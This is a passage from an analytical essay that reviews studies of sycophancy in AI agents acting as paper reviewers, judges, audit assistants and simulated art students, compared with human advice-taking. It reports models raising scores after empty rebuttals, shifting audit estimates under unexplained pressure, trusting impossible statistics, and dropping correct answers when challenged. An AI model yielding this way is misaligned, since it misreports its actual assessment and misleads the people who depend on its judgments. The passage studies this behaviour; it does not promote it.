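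*AgentReview* is now mainly of historical interest, and its rebuttals mixed argument with promises. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When AI reviews science*. They had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers from ICLR 2025, then answered each review with a confident rebuttal that offered no new evidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores rose by an average of 0.42 with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. No paper lost points, and the share that gained is given as 81% in the text but 89% in a figure caption.

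Wang and colleagues did not include a run that only asked the reviewer to reconsider, so some of the rise in scores may come from being asked a second time. Random changes of mind can't explain the rise, because they would have lowered some scores too. The rise was also about as large for papers the conference had rejected as for those chosen for oral presentation, so the reviewers didn't defend their criticisms more firmly when the paper was weak.

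Rebuttals with some content can also make reviewers less accurate. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025 in *ReviewerToo* and compared its recommendations with the conference's decisions. An author agent wrote the rebuttals. It had to cite the reviewers' claims or relevant literature, and it could propose revisions. The table shows the percentage of papers that each of three reviewer agents recommended accepting. The theorist gives most weight to formal rigour, the pedagogical reviewer to clarity and the empiricist to experiments.

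| Reviewer | Accepted papers, before rebuttal | Accepted papers, after | Rejected papers, before rebuttal | Rejected papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0 | 88.0 | 31.6 | 55.5 |
| Pedagogical | 48.7 | 76.3 | 11.2 | 50.2 |
| Empiricist | 45.4 | 73.5 | 12.9 | 51.5 |

These percentages rest on an interpretation of figures that *ReviewerToo* labels as false-positive and false-negative rates. Error rates that high would contradict the accuracy it reports, but the figures fit its other results if they are the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the agent judged correctly.

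On this reading, the reviewers recommended more good papers after the rebuttal, but the increase was larger for papers the conference had rejected. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank by 10 to 12 percentage points for every reviewer. The reviewers had therefore become more generous and also worse at telling the papers apart.

Sahu and colleagues cautiously suggest sycophancy as the reason. Another possible reason is that a fluent author agent defends weak papers as plausibly as strong ones, which would mislead even a reviewer that isn't sycophantic. Running the same reviewers with an empty rebuttal would help separate these explanations.

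### What human reviewers do at this stage

Human reviewers change their scores much less often. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared 73,231 scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 before and after the rebuttal. Reviewers left 75–81% of scores unchanged, raised 17–23% and lowered about 1%. Real authors can add experiments and corrections, so these reviewers often had better reasons to change their scores than the models that faced empty rebuttals.

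But an unchanged score doesn't always show conviction. Reviewers joined the discussion with the author for only half of the reviews in 2025 and 40% in 2024. A busy human reviewer can ignore a rebuttal, but the program makes a reviewer agent respond to it.

When human reviewers raised a score, the rebuttal was more likely to contain clarifications backed by evidence, while vague defences tended to accompany unchanged scores. This is roughly what the reasons criterion requires, though Kargaran and colleagues stress that their results are only correlations. The reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores predicted score changes better than anything the author wrote.

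*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) found much the same at ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Of 3,870 scores, 245 rose and 248 fell, and the best predictor of a change was the distance between a reviewer's score and those of the others. Human reviewers may therefore yield too, but more to their colleagues than to the author. Experiments on this have had mixed results. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious colleagues, but a randomised trial at another conference found no herding.

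Liu and colleagues tested whether people change their scores enough when they have a good reason. They recruited 108 researchers to review an invented paper. One group first saw a results figure that appeared to have frozen, making the method seem to improve on the baseline by 0.02 points instead of 0.40. After these reviewers had given their scores, the team blamed a technical error, showed them the working figure and let them revise. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of a second group, which had seen the working figure from the start.

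This design would also suit reviewer agents, because the second group shows how far the first should move. If an agent raises its score above the one a fresh copy gives with the same evidence, the extra rise is unwarranted.

### An audit assistant under pressure

Wang's audit study, published in November 2026, tests current models in a judging role where documents determine the correct answer. The agent assists Jordan Lee, a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one of six cases, the company has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1,950,000. Management explains the difference with two customers' payment plans, worth $550,000 each, but provides documents for only one. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of $1,400,000.

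Nine models worked through each case eight times and reached the supported estimate in 371 of 432 runs. Wang analysed only those 371 runs and continued each one separately with 15 different messages. In the basic messages, the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate or the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high or too low and asked the agent to reconsider, without giving a reason. In a control message, the agent was only asked to confirm or revise its estimate. Wang counted the agent as yielding if it moved its estimate by more than $110,000 in the requested direction.

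The table shows the percentage of runs in which the models yielded. "Lower" means the challenger wanted a lower estimate, closer to management's figure.

| Models | Partner, lower | Partner, higher | Peer, lower | Peer, higher | CFO, lower | CFO, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-6 and Claude models | 2 | 25 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90 | 92 | 35 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
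| Granite 4.2 30B | 19 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The client's CFO almost never got the lower estimate, which would have made the company look more profitable. The partner had more success, especially with Gemma and Qwen. Granite's figures come from only 16 runs. Among the six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 yielded to the partner's request for a higher estimate least often (2% of the time) and Claude Haiku 5.5 most often (50%).

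This is partly because a partner supervises the work and auditing standards treat a partner's comments as a legitimate input, so an assistant has more reason to listen to the partner than to the client. But an agent that only deferred to its superior would move its estimate in both directions, as Gemma and Qwen did. The GPT-6 and Claude models moved theirs almost only upward. They probably already leaned towards caution, as auditors should, and the objection prompted them to act on it. Raising the estimate was still wrong, because it disregarded evidence that management had documented.

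In other messages, the challenger added a career inducement. The partner mentioned Lee's good chances in the coming promotion round, and the CFO mentioned a vacancy at the client. Wang compared these messages with ones that contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a meeting room or an office move. The models yielded in 52 of 1,484 runs with the inducement and in 194 with the irrelevant sentence.

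The models often referred the matter to someone more senior instead of yielding. They did so in 611 of 742 runs after the CFO hinted at a job, compared with 40 after the CFO made an irrelevant remark. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, although it escalated every time the CFO hinted at a job. Wang observes that the profession's ethics code treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence but leaves accountants to judge a superior's hint of promotion. The models behaved alike except where the rules weren't explicit, even though the prompt contained no text from the standards.

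Qwen yielded to the partner in about 91% of runs when the message contained only the challenge, but in 42% when the partner also mentioned a meeting room, which was irrelevant to the estimate. Much of Qwen's deference evidently depended on features of the message unrelated to reasons or authority.

Every challenge in this study lacked evidence, and every estimate was right before the challenge, so the results don't show whether the models would accept a second set of documents from the same CFO. They also cover only one task, with the commercial models set to low reasoning effort.

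### An author agent that accepts every demand

An author agent can make the converse mistake. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the reviewer asks for more experiments, broader comparisons, clearer methods and a discussion of limitations. The author agent promises nearly all of it and disputes very little, although it can't run experiments. According to the area chair's summary, the reviewers appreciated the commitment but kept their scores because there was no revised paper to judge.

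Gao and colleagues had people rate real author responses, and those raters would probably not have liked this one either. The responses they rated as weak were usually polite and admitted the faults, but tended not to say how the authors would fix them. The strong ones often disagreed with the reviewer and explained why.

An author agent can't satisfy every reviewer when one wants the theory section removed and another wants the whole paper to be theory. In *AgentReview*, the author agent answers each review in a separate document, so it can promise both changes without contradicting itself in either document. In *ReviewerToo*, the author agent writes a single rebuttal to all the reviews, where such a conflict would be visible. Neither study set out to test how an author agent handles conflicting requests.

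The averaging model from earlier shows what could happen over repeated revisions. Suppose reviewer A wants a paper with no theory and reviewer B wants one that is all theory. If the author moves halfway towards each reviewer in turn, the share of theory ends up alternating between one-third after A's comments and two-thirds after B's, whatever the author originally planned. If the author adopts each demand in full, the paper alternates between no theory and all theory, and the final version matches what the last reviewer wanted.

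Giving an agent conflicting demands from different reviewers would be a useful test of sycophancy because the experimenter doesn't need to know which reviewer is right. If one reviewer wants a section deleted and another wants it expanded, no evidence could justify promising both, so an agent that does has accepted at least one demand without good reason. Repeating the test without telling the agent to act as a novice would show whether that role was responsible.

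### Harsh, lenient and movable reviewers

A low score and a readiness to change it are different faults, which two formulas help to separate:

first score = merit + leniency + error

If a harsh reviewer, one with negative leniency, takes two points off every paper, the ranking doesn't change and an area chair can add the points back. A movable reviewer gives the critic's view a high weight, the *w* of the averaging model, regardless of the critic's reasons. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and two papers both start at 5. If one author argues for an 8 and the other says nothing, the papers end at 5.9 and 5. No fixed correction can remove this error, because it depends on which authors argue for higher scores.

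The malicious reviewers in *AgentReview* initially scored papers almost two points lower than their colleagues did, and then moved only 0.12 points towards them. Extreme harshness or leniency also loses information, because a reviewer that rejects everything gives no ranking that could be corrected. In *ReviewerToo*, agents told to be critical or permissive were barely better than chance at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

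A judge model that gives consistent verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly can still change them under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Changes that added no information, such as repeating the question, altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model, while scripted objections altered 25–71%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model without pressure, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

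Most of the changes moved away from the correct answer, partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts to change than wrong ones. These judges also heard from only one side, unlike the judge in Yao and colleagues' debates, which couldn't agree with both debaters.

### Why averaging does not restore independence

Conferences use several reviewers so that individual errors cancel out. If three reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. In *ReviewerToo*, a majority vote of all the reviewer agents agreed with the conference on 75.1% of papers, compared with 71.9% for the best single agent.

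If the reviewers see one another's scores and each moves halfway to the average, their disagreement halves, which makes the panel look more certain. The average doesn't change, so it is no more accurate than before.

The average gets worse if some reviewers have more influence than others. Suppose the second and third reviewers each move halfway towards the first, perhaps because it spoke first. The average of the final scores then gives the first reviewer's error a weight of two-thirds and the other two a weight of one-sixth each. Its standard deviation is

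√((2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)²) ≈ 0.71

This is the error one would expect from two independent reviewers, so the panel is in effect one reviewer smaller. If the others fully adopt the first reviewer's score, the average reflects only one opinion, however many scores it includes.

An area chair can easily mistake three matching scores for three separate confirmations, and judges can make the same mistake. In *Jagged Judges*, the most effective opening objection was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

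Gao and colleagues propose hiding reviewers' scores from one another and leaving the area chair to weigh the differences. A simulation can easily do this, and can also save the reviewers' first scores, which can't be recovered from the average of the final ones. Hiding the scores doesn't help when all the reviewers read the same persuasive rebuttal. If each reviewer raises its score by half a point, the average also rises by half a point, and adding more copies of the same model won't lower it.

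## How far such agents can stand in for people

An agent that yields more than the evidence justifies could still be a realistic stand-in for a person, if people yield as much. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments measuring how far people move toward advice, and the results give a standard for comparison.

### How much weight people give advice

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight on advice was 0.39.

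When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People tend to give advice less weight than that. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. People may also start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that both explanations can be true.

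Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review listed the judge's confidence, information about the adviser and the type of task among the likely influences. The meta-analysis found the clearest effect for information about the adviser. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reported that people gave advice an average weight of only 0.24 in the first study, and later studies found that people took more advice when they were less sure of their own estimate or trusted the adviser more.

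People adapt to the quality of an adviser, but not enough. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers of varying accuracy and confidence. The participants relied more on some advisers than on others, which usually improved their answers, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgment. This was especially true with the better advisers, and it happened even when the researchers told participants how accurate they and the advisers were.

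These experiments are weaker evidence about a teacher's authority over a student, because people received the advice through a computer in 111 of the 129 data sets, and most of the exchanges were anonymous. The averages may also be slightly too high, since Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias and the usual calculation counts a move away from the advice as zero.

When people had no particular information about an adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on factual questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The second result is the most relevant to art, but those questions include stock forecasts and ratings of services, which are very different from judgments about one's own painting.

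An average can hide very different kinds of behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and separated people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by contrast, the advice came from a language model and was wrong half the time. Responses there clustered around either declining the advice or fully adopting it, and in several groups most people adopted it.

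If ten students give their mentor's suggestions an average weight of 0.4, all ten might move 40% of the way toward each suggestion, or four might adopt it fully and six ignore it. Ten copies of an agent that always moves 40% of the way would match the average in both classes but badly misrepresent the second.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Few studies test language models in quite the same way as people. *Human aversion?* (2025) calculates the weight a model gives to each of two advisers from how close its final prediction is to theirs. This method doesn't measure how far the advice moved the model from an initial prediction of its own.

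Pradhan and Goley (2026) used a closer equivalent in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Their models read a workplace message thread in which one of four sources disagreed with the others about a figure, such as customer retention. The dissenter described a plausible method and gave statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. In some runs, the prompt also included a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The models then estimated the figure. A score of 0 means the model stayed with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure.

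| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

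Without the checklist, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this, because all six models nearly always spotted the impossible margin in the retention case when they reviewed that claim by itself. The dissenter's sound description of a method may have justified some movement toward the dissenter's view, but the impossible figures should have counted against it.

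In Pradhan and Goley's study, adding a checklist to the prompt widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5. By the reasons criterion, that is an improvement. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, since the checklist often reduced trust in valid statistics too, but the wider gap supports a milder conclusion. However, an agent responding to a real critic would not have a checklist of the critic's mistakes.

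Other researchers have found that models can judge advice without acting on their judgment. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents rated advised actions on a scale from −1 to 1, giving harmful advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54, but both kinds could sway what they did. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that on some logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

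Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight a model keeps on its first opinion after it sees a suggested answer. Under Bayes' rule this weight is 1, because new evidence multiplies the earlier odds without discounting them. On arithmetic problems the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and a rival answer 0.20, which is odds of 4 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, the odds shrink to 4^0.4, or about 1.74, and the probability falls to 0.64, even before the model counts any evidence for the rival answer.

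Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared how models update their confidence with how Bayes' rule says they should. They asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then gave it another model's answer and supposed accuracy. Opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount.

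After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when it was visible. An artist agent might likewise defend its plans better if its prompt included its original intentions. In *Creative Agents*, the artist agent's memory contained its replies to the mentor instead of those intentions.

Models also seem to rely more on others' opinions when they are uncertain, as people do. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models combined a private clue with opinions from other people or AI systems, and the correct weight for each was 1. When every clue and opinion was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the opinions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. With more reliable information, they gave too little weight to both. Criticism of a painting is probably closer to the uncertain case.

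A model's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to whether it will follow that adviser. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but when they had to bet on one or the other, they significantly favoured the algorithm in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which separated the adviser's label from the adviser's accuracy, found that models followed human experts more than they followed other language models. The type of adviser evidently matters, but its effect depends on the task.

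### Agents and people in the same task

Two studies from 2026 gave people and agents the same task, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) built "digital twins" of 341 people from their demographics and personality scores. Each person had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings and then had the chance to revise their own. The twins did the same task and saw the same ratings as their human counterparts.

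In 11 of the 12 models, the twins' revisions followed the gap between their first rating and their peers' average more closely than people's revisions did, and the difference was significant in eight. The twins also changed their ratings more. However, this measure can overstate conformity. A first rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like a move toward the group even if the peers had no influence. Proma and colleagues used a setting that makes models' answers more random, so a run without the peers' ratings would have helped show how much of the change was due to chance.

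Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found that agents accommodated their partners less than people do. They paired 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, in a foraging game in which richer locations carried a higher risk of attack. Each pair foraged midway between its members' choices. Partners moved toward each other, as people do, but in a model fitted to their choices, the partner's outcome had a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 in people.

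People and agents also compromised differently. People moved more when they were far from their partner's position, and tended to move closer when the partner had just done so. The agents responded only weakly to distance and didn't detectably reciprocate. Their role descriptions gave each a fixed attitude to risk, which may have made them less likely to compromise. The partner also wasn't a critic, so the result doesn't show that a novice artist would resist a mentor's criticism.

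The table shows why the figures in this literature are hard to combine.

| Study | What the figure measures | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Share of the distance moved toward advice | 0.39 | – |
| Pradhan and Goley | Pull of one source against the others, valid statistics | – | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Change in confidence divided by the change Bayes' rule allows, opposing advice | – | 2.58 |
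| Proma and colleagues | Correlation between distance from peers and change of view, models without extended reasoning | 0.325 | 0.471 |
| Okada and colleagues | Weight on a partner's outcome | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Only the last two rows allow a direct comparison. They suggest that whether an agent is more easily persuaded than a person depends on the task, the role and the model.

### A real art student and a simulated one

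Nobody seems to have measured how much weight art students, real or simulated, put on advice. The general results give little reason to expect a real student to resist it. A student who has no settled view on a question of taste and regards the mentor as an expert might well move halfway toward the mentor's view after one comment, so a simulated novice that did the same wouldn't be unrealistic.

The difference may be greater over repeated rounds. A real student has years of habits, other teachers, and pictures they love for reasons they could explain. If people discount advice because they know their own reasons best, a student should be especially slow to give up a picture they care about. An artist agent has only a short role description to weigh against the critic's full reasons, so the critic's side of the argument is often better documented.

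There is little direct evidence on criticism of artwork. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) gave 38 digital artists feedback from GPT-4o mini on their unfinished illustrations. Most were in their early twenties and had at least three years' experience. They described choosing the suggestions that suited them. One planned to use the advice on anatomy but leave colour for later. Another, who usually worked in muted colours, liked the idea of vivid accents and promised to try them.

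Only four participants sent their work from before and after the feedback. Some pictures followed suggestions directly, while in others the suggestions accounted for few of the changes or were hard to find. The three people who explicitly called the feedback unhelpful described themselves as advanced or professional artists. One objected that there was no way to tell whether the AI understood the artist's vision.

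This fits the idea that novices are easier to teach, but it can't show how much easier. The sessions lasted about half an hour, the critic was a program rather than a teacher, and the participants came from the first author's online following. A person's promise to try brighter colours is also no better evidence of a changed style than an agent's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found a chatbot adviser more trustworthy and convincing than a human one, but that their donations didn't differ between chatbot advice, human advice and no advice.

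To learn how far these agents can stand in for students, researchers would need to give both the same critiques and compare the work they produce over several weeks or rounds.

### What a pliable agent is still good for

Anthis and colleagues argue that simulation is promising despite such gaps, because human studies are expensive, some populations are hard to recruit, and some results so far are impressive. They cite a test covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. Another project built agents from long interviews with 1,052 people. The agents predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

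Neither result involved an artist who repeatedly revises work for a mentor. Anthis and colleagues accept that accuracy on familiar surveys may not carry over to new settings, and that an agent can match people's behaviour for very different reasons. Mooney and colleagues found an example in conversations between agents, where pairs with similar preferences agreed more, as people do. But pairs that shared a strong liking scored 4.8 out of 5 for agreement, while pairs that shared a strong dislike scored only 2.6. A simulated jury whose members all disliked a painting might therefore appear divided.

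Anthis and colleagues suggest making simulations less sycophantic by reducing the influence of the training that turns models into helpful assistants. That may not be enough, since the small models Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers most often before they had received that training.

The other suggestion is to have the model predict as an expert instead of playing the student. The model would read about a student and a critique, then estimate how many such students would follow each piece of advice. This seems more promising for art simulations, because no one asks the model to give way. The forecasts would still need checking against real students.

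Some uses don't depend on realistic agents. A programmer can use a compliant artist to check that critiques reach the right agent and that the memory doesn't cut sentences short, and a stubborn one to test what happens after a refusal. A theorist can assume that every artist yields readily to the same mentor and ask whether their styles would converge. Anthis and colleagues also think simulations are ready for cautious use in pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm because people will test it later.

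Claims about human creativity or peer review are different, because the agents' readiness to yield may have produced the result.

Simulated agents can reliably show which of two kinds of mentor works better only if they are equally pliable under both. But their pliability varies with the style of feedback. Kim and Khashabi found that casual remarks swayed models more than formal critiques did. If a simulation compared a chatty mentor with a formal one, researchers could mistake this quirk of the models for a fact about teaching.

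### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment that varied both the role and the feedback could tell instructed deference, sycophancy and warranted updating apart. Every run would start from the same saved painting and its description, and the artist would have one of three roles:

- *pliable*, a novice who is easily persuaded
- *neutral*, an artist with no stated skill or temperament
- *firm*, an established artist with a settled style

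One critic would prefer warm colours and the other cool. Each would write three kinds of critique in advance, so that all the artists received the same words. The first kind would give accurate, specific reasons, for example that a warmer figure would stand out from the background. The second would have the form of a reason but no content, such as "warmer colours would follow from what this picture needs". The third would be a detailed critique of a different painting.

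Combining three roles, two tastes and three kinds of critique gives 18 conditions. In three more, one for each role, the artist would reflect and repaint without any critique. The prompt should leave out the critics' past accuracy, since an opinion from a critic known to be reliable is evidence even without an explanation.

Someone who doesn't know the role, the critic or the critic's taste would then rate each new painting from 0 (entirely cool) to 10 (entirely warm). A separate rating for quality would keep the researchers from mistaking obedience for improvement. They should also save what the artist writes about the critique.

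Opposite critics help to remove a model's own leanings. Suppose the warm critic's ideal is 9 and the cool critic's is 1. If the artist gives both the same weight, any drift toward warmth that would have happened anyway affects both groups equally and cancels out:

weight on advice = (average rating after the warm critic − average rating after the cool critic) / (9 − 1)

Averages of 6.2 and 3.8 would give a weight of 0.30, even if the model had a habit of adding red to everything.

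As an example of how to read the results for one critic, suppose two artists start with a painting rated 3 and the warm critic's ideal is 9. The full distance between the two ratings is 6.

| Artist | Rating after good reasons | Weight | Rating after empty reasons | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.50 | 5.8 | 0.47 |
| B | 5.4 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 0.05 |

An experiment that used only critiques with good reasons would find the two artists much alike, with A slightly more open to advice. The result for the empty critique shows that A hardly responded to the reasons, which indicates deference. B moved almost as far as A when given good reasons but barely moved without them, which indicates updating. If B also reached 3.3 when it reflected without a critique, the empty critique had no effect on it.

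The roles would then help to explain A's deference. If A had the pliable role and the same model had weights of 0.40 and 0.05 in the neutral role, the role description would be responsible. If the model also had weights of 0.50 and 0.47 in the neutral role, it would be just as deferential without instructions, and training would be the likelier cause. Similar weights in the firm role would mean that the model yielded even against its instructions.

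Giving the same critiques to a group of art students would show whether A or B responds more like a person. People sometimes accept empty reasons too, so A might be the more realistic student. B would still be better for revising a real manuscript.
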